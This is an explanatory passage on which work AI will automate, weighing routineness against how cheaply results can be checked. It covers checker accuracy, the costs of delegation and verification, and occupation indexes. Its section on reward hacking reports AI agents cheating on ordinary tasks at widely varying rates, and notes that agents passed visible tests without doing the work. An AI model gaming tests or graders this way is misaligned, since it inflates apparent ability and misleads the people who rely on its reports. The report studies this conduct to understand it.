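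Whether this process reaches every task depends on two numbers. σ is how easily the economy can substitute the output of one task for that of another, and η is how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. If σ × η is 1 or less, machines eventually take over all tasks, because people still need the output of tasks with little data, so the economy keeps producing it and data on those tasks accumulates. If σ × η is greater than 1, spending can shift towards tasks that already have plenty of data, those tasks pull further ahead, and machines may never take over the rest.

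Data from one task can also help automate another, as data from insurance calls might help with banking calls. If chains of such spillovers connect every pair of tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever σ and η are. Progress can still be very uneven, with a cluster of closely related, data-rich tasks automated quickly and the rest of the economy later.

With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so automation slows as fewer tasks remain. In an invented example, the share might be 20% after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty, with each halving taking twice as long as the last. Wages in the fully automated case rise at first and then stagnate.

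In this model, the amount of recorded work a task generates predicts whether AI will automate it, and that amount is more closely related to repetitiveness than to verifiability. A call centre produces millions of transcripts even if no one can tell which calls went well. But AI can use transcripts only for imitation if they aren't labelled with how well the call went. On machine-checkable problems, AI can create its own data by practising, so the data shortage that Farboodi and colleagues describe should slow it least there.

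Developers are trying to bring the same advantage to office work. Farboodi and colleagues cite firms that build simulated workplaces where an AI system can practise a white-collar job using email, chat and coding tools. Developers can reset a simulated office after each attempt, which they can't do with a real one, but they still need a way to score the work.

### When checking is harder than doing

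A reply to Karpathy published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, compares AI with quantum computing. Quantum computers also make mistakes, but people plan to use them on problems such as finding the prime factors of a huge number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. People often use AI where no such check exists. The software developer Tim Bray read a biography of himself on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, and found that some of the cited sources did not support its claims. He also found some big errors and many small ones that nobody else would have noticed, so a reliable checker would have had to ask him. The reply concludes that verification might prove harder than training the models, though it also calls Karpathy's focus on verification a huge step forward.

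Checking can be harder than doing, even in pure mathematics. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but someone who sees only the product would find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if the two primes come with the product. Kim calls such help auxiliary information, and gives the example of a model that writes test cases from a customer's instructions before it writes the code. Other examples are the model's written reasoning and a second model's criticism of the answer. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what developers require the model to provide with it.

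Some claims stay hard to check even with such help, because they cover every possible case. If someone points out a security hole in a program, an engineer can usually confirm it quickly. But to confirm that the program has no holes, the engineer has to rule out everything an attacker might try, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A formal proof can cover all cases, but a person still has to check that the theorem describes what they want.

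Only part of a programmer's work is machine-checkable. A machine can easily check whether code passes its tests, but often can't easily check whether the code is secure, is easy to maintain and does what the customer wanted.

### How good a checker has to be

When a problem is hard, most of the answers that pass an imperfect checker can be wrong. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and 1% are right. If the checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so only about 17% of the passing answers are right. If the checker passes just 0.1% of the wrong answers, about 10 get through, and about 91% of the passing answers are right.

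The same checker does much better on easier problems, as the table shows. It gives the share of passing answers that are right.

| Share of attempts that are right | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Checker passes 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

Harder problems need more accurate checkers. Tests that are good enough for homework may be worthless for research. Formal proof is a favourable case partly because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so developers can let a model try thousands of times and trust the one attempt that passes.

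Two checkers can be much better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each accepts 5% of wrong answers, both together accept only 0.25%, and the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 17% to about 80%. If both accept the same wrong answers, the second adds nothing.

A checker's mistakes do less harm in training than in use, as long as they are random. In the example, the average score is about 0.06, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.94 in the policy gradient, while wrong answers get about −0.01 on average. Most of the reinforced attempts are still wrong, but in different ways, so their effects partly cancel out and the model drifts towards right answers.

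If the wrong answers that pass share a feature, their effects add up instead. Suppose the checker is a program that looks for certain words, and 5% of wrong answers contain them. Those answers start out five times as common as right ones and earn the same score, so the easiest way for the model to raise its score is to use the words more often.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the test without achieving the aim. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maximising the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure viewing time precisely, but viewers who stay up until three in the morning may not think the system served them well.

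AI systems also cheat after training, at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models and reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the figures for several others.

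| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between neighbours in the table mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

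Because all the models faced the same scenarios, the spread must come mostly from the models and how their developers trained them. Developers can therefore build a capable agent that seldom cheats. The tracker doesn't measure how often models exploited the checkers during training, though, and a low rate on 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate on a firm's own tests.

Instructions also affect whether AI agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Many firms accept code on roughly those terms. If a model learns to pass tests instead of doing the work, its pass rate, the usual sign that AI can do a task, rises faster than its real ability. Pass rates rise fastest on machine-checkable tasks, so some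 of AI's apparent lead there may be false. The lead is most likely to be real where the checker is hardest to fool, as in formal proof.

### Rubrics and AI graders

One way to train models on hard-to-check tasks is to write a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points for each. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good memo on whether to renew an office lease, but an expert can list what one must contain, such as the yearly cost of each option, the tenant's notice deadline and a clear recommendation. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's work, marks which criteria each memo meets, and the total score goes into the policy gradient as Rᵢ. A memo that meets seven criteria out of ten scores higher than one that meets six, so the rubric also supplies the continuous reward that most right-or-wrong tests lack.

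Graders do better when they have more information, so Kim suggests giving them what a human judge would use, such as an expert's model answer. Kim suspects that Google DeepMind and OpenAI did something like this to train models for the International Mathematical Olympiad, by comparing proofs in ordinary language with proofs written by experts.

Grading with a rubric widens the range of tasks that a program can score, and it answers the objection that Wei's conditions cover only puzzles and code. But a grader can make the same mistake every time. If it tends to score long, confident memos too generously, the model will learn to write them. A rubric also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, such as a neighbour's plan to start building works. And nobody can know the grader's error rate until someone checks its scores against human judgments.

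If developers can make a task checkable by paying experts to write rubrics, then verifiability depends partly on investment, and the first tasks to become checkable will be those that recover the cost. Insurance claims would come before obscure tax provisions because there are more of them. The fixed-cost argument for automating repetitive work first would then apply to the checker as well as the agent.

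The claim also risks being circular. If any task counts as verifiable once some AI grader can score it, a defender can attribute every success to a grader and every failure to a grader that wasn't good enough. The claim is testable only if researchers rate how checkable tasks are before they see how well AI does them, and say whether AI graders count. Wei's five conditions make this possible for code and formal proofs, which a program can already score. For the lease memo, the rating depends on how often the grader passes a bad memo, and only people who can recognise a bad memo can measure that.

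## The case that the cost of human checking decides

A task that is easy to score in training can still be expensive to check in use, as when a radiologist has to judge whether an AI system has read a scan correctly. Some economists argue that the cost of checking in use decides where AI is worth using, and that people should hand over a task only if they can afford to check the result.

### What it costs to automate a task and to check it

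Catalini and colleagues set out this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* with a model that gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to check = wage × feedback delay / experience

Complexity is the number of hard-to-measure things that affect the right answer, so it is high for business strategy and low for sorting invoices. Knowledge includes published science and a firm's private records. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

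The cost of checking depends on the expert checker's wage, the feedback delay and the checker's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds for a compiler's error message to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. Suppose the problems in a contract take two hours to come to light, and a lawyer with an experience score of 1 charges $200 an hour. Checking then costs $400. With a lawyer whose score is 2, it would cost $200 at the same hourly rate, but $600 if that lawyer charged $600 an hour. Catalini and colleagues warn that experts' pay may well rise faster than their speed, which would make expert checking too expensive in many fields.

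The formula counts waiting time as paid working time. At $200 an hour, seven years of working time comes to about $2.8 million, and no fund pays anyone that much to check one investment. Catalini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that someone stays responsible for the investment until the outcome is clear. That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it combines the expert's working time with a wait that may take no work.

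An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Checking is affordable when it costs less than the most that anyone will pay to be sure of the result. Catalini and colleagues call automation safe only when a task meets both conditions. As with machine-checkable tasks, nobody has to write down the steps of the task.

### Four zones and a gap

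The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The table gives an example of each.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: short pieces of code | Runaway Risk Zone: long-term corporate strategy |
| Person is cheaper than an agent | Human Artisan Zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure Tacit Zone: mentoring a troubled teenager |

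Catalini and colleagues include corporate strategy, perhaps surprisingly, among the tasks that are cheap to automate. They attribute the danger in such fields to how easy the work is to fake. An agent can write a persuasive plan and hit its quarterly targets, yet the plan's faults may not show for years.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that of 100 tasks, agents are cheaper at 60, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are in both groups. The gap is 10 points, but 25 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents are cheaper and people can't afford to check the work. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't do more cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unchecked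 tasks, not the gap, as the source of the danger.

They also argue that the gap will widen. In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply rises in proportion to computing power. If it is 30% today, one doubling of computing power takes it to 60% and a second takes it to the limit of 100%. Checking, however, depends on experience that people build up over years. The problem would get worse if automating junior work left fewer people to become experts, or if firms relied on AI checkers with the same blind spots as the systems they check.

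This forecast follows from the assumptions that enough computing makes every task cheap to automate and that checking doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) gives a strong form of the second assumption, attributing the time that checking takes to biology. The paper's version is weaker because it allows for tools that condense an agent's behaviour into a few signals an expert can review quickly, and for simulated practice that builds experience faster.

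The paper is a theoretical model with no empirical calibration. Catalini and colleagues show what would happen if their assumptions held. They don't estimate the two costs from data, sort a sample of real tasks into the zones or measure the gap, so they don't show that it is happening.

### Measurable and non-measurable work

Catalini and colleagues separate machine work from human work by whether the task can be measured, regardless of how much training it used to require. In the Farsight interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Christian Catalini lists legal due diligence, financial modelling, medical triage and journalism among the vulnerable tasks. He expects the effects to appear first in software, which has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests.

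Work that nobody can measure today may also become measurable, because AI can turn recordings, images and free text into structured data. Catalini calls appeals to taste and judgment "mostly cope", but he exempts frontier research, politics and the work of deciding what is worth caring about.

"Measurable" can mean that a task has a metric or that people can affordably check the result, and some tasks are measurable only in the first sense. An agent that runs a pension fund can work towards higher monthly returns, which anyone can calculate, but it costs too much to confirm that the agent isn't building up a risk that will surface in ten years. The metric makes the task cheap to automate, but automating it without that confirmation is dangerous. When Catalini and colleagues say that AI takes over measurable work, they mean work with a metric, which is close to the claim about machine-checkable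 tasks. How much of that work is useful then depends on human checking.

### When handing over a task pays

A person with one task to finish needs a simpler rule than a theory of the whole economy. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, supply one. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task from scratch. The expected time for handing over is:

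time = AI's cost + checking time + (chance of an error × chance of catching it × time by hand)

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes by hand. Using the AI takes the equivalent of 2 minutes, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking catches every error. The worker redoes one report in five, which adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. Giving the report to the AI therefore takes the equivalent of 14 minutes plus checking time, so it is worthwhile only if checking takes less than 46 minutes.

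A more accurate AI raises that limit only slightly. At 95% accuracy, redoing takes 3 minutes on average and the limit is 55 minutes. Even if the AI were always right, a worker who still checked its work would save no time once the check took 58 minutes. To save a large part of the hour, the worker has to check much faster than they could write the report, or stop checking.

Most checks miss some errors. If this check catches only half, the worker redoes one report in ten instead of one in five, and handing over takes 8 minutes plus checking. Poor checking therefore reduces the time recorded on a timesheet, but one report in ten now goes out wrong, and a sensible rule has to include the damage from those errors. The table shows the longest checking time at which handing over is still worthwhile, assuming that the worker makes no mistakes by hand.

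| Cost of a missed error | Check catches all errors | Check catches 90% | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 46 minutes | 46 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 5 hours | 46 minutes | 41 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 hours | 46 minutes | 35 minutes | Never pays |

In the top row, it makes no difference whether the worker catches an error, because a missed error takes up as much time as redoing the report. In the bottom row, a check that misses half the errors leaves an average of 60 minutes of damage per report, which is already as long as it takes to write the report by hand.

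Allowing for human mistakes changes the result in AI's favour. Suppose the worker gets one report in ten wrong by hand and each wrong report loses five hours. Working by hand then takes 90 minutes on average, including the time lost to mistakes. If checking catches all the AI's errors, handing the report over takes 20 minutes plus checking time. The 20 minutes include the time lost when the worker redoes a report and gets it wrong. Handing over therefore saves time as long as checking takes less than 70 minutes, which is longer than writing the report takes. The comparison is a little unfair to the worker, though, because nobody checks the reports written by hand.

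In this model, a worker usually does best by handing over either all similar reports or none, because if handing over one saves time, handing over all of them saves more. A small improvement in checking speed can therefore move a worker from writing every report by hand to writing none. Huang and colleagues find that the switch becomes more gradual if relying heavily on AI has its own drawbacks, such as the effort of changing how one works.

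### When the worker and the employer disagree

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from a mistake. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer.

Suppose a worker is bad at spotting AI errors and finds a task tiring enough that avoiding it is worth 1.5 points to them. Handing the task to AI unchecked lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points from this but saves 1.5 in effort, so they hand the task over. The employer loses 2.6 points and saves 0.45, because it bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

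Better AI can make the employer worse off. If another worker would give up only 1.25 points to avoid the effort, that worker does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 points by handing the task over, and so stops doing it. The employer ends up about 0.9 points worse off. As one remedy, Huang and colleagues consider paying workers to check, which works only if the employer can see whether they did. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, on employees who use AI without telling their managers. Those managers don't know whether anyone checked the AI's work.

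Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to real records, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone got 17 right, the AI alone got 14, and the two together got 15. They estimate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, and that checking took about 60% as long as reading a scan unaided. The fitted model implies that this clinician should work without AI.

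Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and the evidence is too weak to make it more than that. A difference of two scans in 38 could easily be chance. The checking time is also uncertain. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the researchers subtracted an allowance for using the software before calculating how long the checking took.

### Novelty and checking together

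Before anyone can check a result, someone has to say what they want. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats a task as a long series of small decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI can't reliably predict what the person would choose. The person then has to spell out that choice.

Novel tasks and non-routine tasks are different. Nobody can write down rules for a good thank-you letter, but a language model was trained on so many that it needs little guidance. A company's own rule for rounding invoices is explicit, yet the model can't apply it until somebody provides it.

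In one of the simulations, Liang combines novelty with verifiability, which in this case means how far a program can check the result:

human effort per decision = n × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

In this formula, n is the share of decisions that are novel, and v runs from 0, where a program can check nothing, to 1, where it can check everything. The unit is the effort of spelling out one decision. The 0.8 reflects how much the AI can correct by itself when it has an automatic check, 0.05 is the human effort of checking one decision, and 0.02 covers coordination. The table applies the formula to tasks with 10% and 80% novel decisions, using Liang's examples.

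| | A program can check everything | A program can check nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.04 (routine bug fixes) | 0.17 (standard reports) |
| 80% novel | 0.18 (a new algorithm with a set of tests) | 0.87 (frontier research, product strategy) |

A standard report and a new algorithm need almost the same human effort, so neither novelty nor verifiability is enough to rank the tasks. But this result depends on how hard human checking is, and Liang picked the 0.05 as an illustration. If checking a decision took half as much effort as spelling it out, the human effort would be 0.62 for the standard report and still 0.18 for the algorithm, so verifiability would matter much more than novelty.

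The formula doesn't suit formal proof. At 0.18 per decision, a 10,000-step proof would take as much human effort as spelling out 1,800 steps, but the mathematician only has to state the theorem. Liang puts such tasks in a separate category, where the goal is fully specified, a machine can check whether it has been met, and human effort doesn't grow with the size of the task. Liang thinks few goals are like that. For example, someone who gives an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year may realize only after seeing the proposal that they object to apps that are barely legal.

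For everything else, Liang predicts that a task twice as large will take about twice the human effort, and that better AI will lower the effort per decision without changing this proportion. The prediction follows mostly from Liang's assumptions that a fixed share of decisions is novel and that each novel decision takes a fixed amount of effort. Liang acknowledges this and adds that an AI system that learned a person's preferences as it worked could break the pattern. Much of the supporting evidence comes from 2025 coding tools, which have improved substantially since.

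### Using AI without checking

People can also use AI without checking its work. Suppose an error in the 60-minute report would waste only 30 minutes. Using the AI unchecked then takes 2 minutes plus an expected 6 minutes lost to errors, or 8 in total. Even an instant, perfect check would raise the total to 14, because redoing a faulty report takes longer than the 30 minutes the error would waste. So for low-stakes work, how long checking takes may not matter.

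The four zones handle such work badly. A caption worth a few cents that costs a dollar to check falls in the Runaway Risk Zone, although a dull caption does no serious harm. Catalini and colleagues calculate the total harm from unchecked work by multiplying the amount of agent work by the share that nobody checks and by how far the agents have drifted from what people want. With 1,000 hours of agent work, 40% of it unchecked and a drift of 10%, the harm is 40 hours. This formula gives an hour of captions the same weight as an hour of drug dosing. The model also gives unchecked work no productive value, whereas in Huang and colleagues' rule an unchecked report is still right 80% of the time.

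High-stakes work can also go unchecked if the AI is reliable enough. At 99% accuracy, with errors that each lose the firm five hours, an unchecked report takes 2 minutes plus an expected 3 minutes lost to errors. The firm needs evidence of that accuracy, which it can get by checking a sample. If it spends 20 minutes checking each of 200 reports and then uses the AI for 10,000, the checking adds 0.4 minutes per report. This is another fixed amount of time that favours repetitive work. Sampling doesn't help much when the true outcome takes years to appear, and the firm has to repeat it whenever the model or the type of report changes.

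A firm that skips checks it ought to make is a harder case for this view. Catalini and colleagues expect this, and argue that using AI unchecked can be rational for the firm when other people bear most of the damage. In the report example, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check takes 20 minutes, an error does five hours of damage, and the firm bears a quarter of it. Skipping the check then does an hour of damage on average, but the firm bears only 15 minutes of that, which is less than the time the check takes.

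| | Total cost | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| AI with checking | 34 minutes | 34 minutes |
| AI without checking | 62 minutes | 17 minutes |

The firm skips the check, although this is the worst option overall and costs even more than doing without AI. It would start checking only if it had to bear more than about 53% of the damage, so Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. They expect firms to keep paying experts to check AI's work in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures cost the firm a lot, and to stop where the harm is spread across many people or takes years to appear.

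Their historical examples support part of this argument. One is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued homes. A buyer learns whether it paid too much only when it sells, so the mistakes accumulated. But Zillow bore those losses itself, so the case is better evidence that slow feedback hides errors than that firms push losses onto others.

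If Catalini and colleagues are right about unchecked use, the cost of checking predicts where AI does some good better than it predicts where firms will use it. A firm that loses nothing by its mistakes will hand over any task that an agent can do more cheaply than a person, whether or not anyone can check the result. Checking costs should affect adoption only where mistakes are expensive for the firm. An accounting firm that has to answer for its audits should be slow to hand over work that is hard to check, while the difficulty of checking should matter little to an agency that sells marketing copy. Neither Catalini and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues test this prediction.

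## How far routine and verifiable tasks overlap across occupations

Researchers can test whether routineness or verifiability better predicts automation only on tasks that have one property without the other. There are fewer of these tasks when the two properties usually occur together.

Economists have scored occupations for routineness since 2003. The closest thing to a verifiability score for every American occupation is the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's estimate of how feasible it is to train AI on a job's tasks.

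### How the RL Feasibility Index works

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave 17,951 O*NET task statements, each with the title of its occupation, to the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The model first classified each task by whether it needs a physical body. It judged that 43.9% do, and these tasks score zero because training environments consist of software. A task can therefore score zero even when it is easy to check. Washing dishes is one example, since anyone can see whether food is left on a plate.

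Every other task received eight scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favourable for training.

| Score | What earns a 10 | What earns a 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | Rare experts disagree about it | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | It needs live markets or people with real stakes | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the information is in digital form | Vital information is in people's heads | 5.8 |
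| Variability | Every instance has the same structure | Every instance is unique | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | One step | Dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Immediate, at every step | Rare, late and only on the whole | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Text, code or direct links between programs | Complicated screens that someone has to click through | 6.6 |
| Output | A finished product that others can inspect | Nothing apart from the process itself | 6.6 |

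The index for a task is:

index = (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100

For example, a bookkeeping task with scores of 8, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8 averages 7.5 and gets an index of 72. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indexes, with more weight on the important tasks.

The index is only partly a measure of verifiability. Verification is one of eight equally weighted scores, so raising it from 1 to 10 adds 12.5 points. The feedback and output scores also relate to checking, but a task with a 1 for verification and a 10 for everything else would still get 87.5, higher than any occupation's average. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not verified. That argument favours using the lowest score instead, because a task can have a high average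 even if one low score makes it untrainable.

Among the 10,045 digital tasks, the variability score has a correlation of 0.80 with the feedback score, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Tasks whose instances look alike are mostly the ones with quick, detailed feedback. This correlation is the best available hint of how much routine and verifiable tasks overlap, but it probably overstates the overlap. One model gave all eight scores in a single response, and it may have raised every score for tasks it rated as suitable for training. A task's instances can also look alike without the task being routine.

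### Clerks and programmers near the top

The ten highest-scoring occupations are mostly office jobs that economists have long classed as routine.

| Occupation | Index |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 75.5 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Order clerks | 74.3 |
| Statistical assistants | 72.0 |
| Travel agents | 71.6 |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 |
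| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | 70.5 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 70.2 |
| Data warehousing specialists | 70.2 |

Automation of the occupations in this table would be consistent with both accounts, so the averages for broad groups of occupations are more informative. Computer and mathematical occupations come first at 56.1, ahead of office and administrative support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Programming and mathematics involve a lot of problem-solving that Autor and colleagues classed as non-routine, so here the index differs from what a routineness score would predict.

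The pay pattern also differs from that of the computer era, when automation hit middle-paid jobs hardest. The index rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 at the top. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink see a resemblance to the earlier pattern, but the peak is now well above the middle.

### Power plant operators, musicians and chief executives

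Across all tasks, the index correlates at 0.912 with Eloundou and colleagues' main measure of exposure to language models. Most of that agreement comes from physical work, which both measures score low. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.379, and to −0.102 with the human-annotated version of the exposure measure. For desk work, then, how much a language model can speed up a task today is a weak predictor of how readily developers can train AI to do it.

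Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists have high exposure but a low index. A language model can help a chief executive write a speech, but nobody can simulate running the company and score the result. Microbiologists do much of their work at a laboratory bench. Power plant operators, gas plant operators and railroad conductors have low exposure but a high index. They handle little text, but instruments show at once whether a decision worked, and they have few choices at each moment.

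The control-room jobs do not favor verifiability over the routine account, because standard measures also count them as routine. *occ2vec* (2021), a paper on representing occupations as numbers, lists the O*NET items behind one such measure. The measure's items for manual work include controlling machines and processes, and working at a pace set by equipment. Autor and colleagues' steel finishing line is a similar case. Both accounts predict that AI could take over the control room, and only the language-model measure does not.

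The list's items for routine office work rate the importance of repeating the same tasks, being exact or accurate, and doing structured work. The exactness item makes the routineness score partly a measure of verifiability, as did the older rating for work that must meet set tolerances.

### An older score that combined them

Economists had a rubric for "suitability for machine learning" before language models. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked online crowd workers to rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) reprints some of the statements, including one that feedback on the success of outputs is immediate and another that the task is "highly routine and repeated frequently". The second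 statement combines routineness and repetitiveness.

Averaging the ratings for routineness and immediate feedback hides the difference between routine and verifiable tasks. Suppose raters gave writing a formal proof a 1 for routineness and a 5 for immediate feedback, and gave copying figures from paper forms a 5 for routineness and a 1 for immediate feedback. Both tasks would average 3, although the routineness account predicts that AI is more likely to automate the copying, and the verifiability account predicts that it is more likely to automate the proof writing.

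Averaging also narrows the differences between occupations, and half of them score between 3.40 and 3.50. The five highest-scoring are concierges, mechanical drafters, funeral directors, credit authorizers and brokerage clerks. Massage therapists score lowest. Credit authorizers and brokerage clerks fit either account, but concierges and funeral directors fit neither very well. This suggests that small differences in the score are mostly noise.

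Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless anticipated the verifiability account. They observed that machine learning tends to suit the most measurable tasks best, which leaves workers with tasks on which their performance is harder to judge. The separate answers to the 23 statements would help in comparing the two accounts, because the raters gave them before anyone knew what language models would be able to do.

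How often workers do a task is a separate question from whether it is routine or verifiable. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) used Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation to infer how automatable individual tasks are. It found almost no correlation between these task estimates and how often workers do the tasks. This is weak evidence about automation, since Frey and Osborne's probabilities were forecasts, but it suggests that experts see a task's frequency and its ease of automation as separate.

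### Routineness says little about exposure

Jeong's *Cognitive-Level Heterogeneity in the Employment Effects of Routine Intensity and AI Exposure* compares the routineness of American jobs with their AI exposure, as measured by Eloundou and colleagues. Across all occupations the correlation was −0.27, so more routine jobs were slightly less exposed. It was +0.12 among mostly mental jobs and −0.08 among mostly manual jobs. Jeong describes the two measures as uncorrelated, which is fair within each group. The overall correlation is negative largely because manual jobs tend to be both routine and less exposed.

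The routineness scores have the flaw noted in Jeong and Lee's work, because the prompt reserved the highest score for tasks that technology can already do without oversight. That should make routine jobs look more exposed than they are, yet the correlation is still close to zero. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, compared a standard routineness index with a separate rating of what a frontier model can do and found a correlation of −0.07 among white-collar jobs.

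Within office work, a job's routineness barely predicts its exposure, meaning whether AI could speed it up. Routineness could still be related to verifiability, because exposure and verifiability are different things. Even if the correlations of +0.12 between routineness and exposure and 0.379 between exposure and the RL index held for the same set of jobs, the correlation between routineness and the RL index could be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.96.

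### How a fair contest would run

To compare the accounts fairly, a researcher needs a routineness score and a verifiability score for each task, and an outcome such as whether firms have given the task to AI. A regression then estimates how the outcome changes with each score while the other stays fixed:

outcome = a + b × R + c × V + d × (R × V) + controls

In the simplest case, R is 1 for a routine task and 0 for any other, and V is 1 for a task that is cheap to check and 0 for any other. The controls are other features that might affect the outcome, such as how often people do the task, what they earn and whether it is physical. Suppose that, with the controls held fixed, AI has taken over these shares of tasks:

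| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40% | 10% |
| Non-routine | 35% | 5% |

The starting rate, a, is 5%. Routineness adds 5 points (b) and verifiability adds 30 (c). These sum to 40%, which is the actual figure for tasks with both properties, so d is zero. This result would favour the verifiability account. If AI had taken over 70% of tasks with both properties, d would be 30 points. Routineness would then matter a great deal only where someone can check the result, and neither account would be right by itself.

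The comparison has to use individual tasks, because averages for occupations don't show whether the routine tasks are also the ones that are easy to check. Suppose half of an occupation's tasks are routine but hard to check, and the other half are non-routine but easy to check. Its average score is one half for each property. An occupation in which half the tasks have both properties and half have neither has the same averages, but only the first occupation could help show whether routineness or verifiability predicts automation.

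The researcher would also have to repeat the regression for capability, adoption and jobs, with a separate version of V for each kind of checking. The raters would have to ignore what AI can already do.

Gan ran a regression of this form with different scores and found the product term hard to estimate, because it rises and falls with the two scores that make it up. If R and V correlate at 0.8, a researcher also needs about 2.8 times as many tasks to estimate b and c as precisely as with uncorrelated scores. O*NET has thousands of digital tasks, so this is manageable. Errors in the scores are a bigger problem because more data doesn't remove them.

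### Why the better-measured property can win

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 450 are both routine and easy to check, 450 are neither, 50 are only routine, and 50 are only easy to check. The two properties have a correlation of 0.8. If AI automated every routine task and no others, verifiability would have no effect on which tasks were automated.

Now suppose raters label verifiability perfectly but mislabel routineness for a random one in five tasks. Of the 500 tasks that are easy to check, 370 are labeled routine, and AI has automated 360 of them (97%). The other 130 are labeled non-routine, but AI has automated 90 of them (69%) because those 90 are really routine. Of the 500 tasks that are hard to check, AI has automated 40 of the 130 labeled routine (31%) and 10 of the 370 labeled non-routine (3%).

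Verifiability has no effect on automation, but it helps predict which tasks are automated because it helps reveal the raters' mistakes. If a task is labeled "non-routine" but is easy to check, the label is probably wrong. This is why verifiability seems to add 67 points when the routine label is held fixed, while the routine label seems to add 28 when verifiability is held fixed. A careful researcher would wrongly conclude from these figures that verifiability matters more than twice as much as routineness.

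| Wrong routineness labels | Wrong verifiability labels | Apparent effect of routineness | Apparent effect of verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
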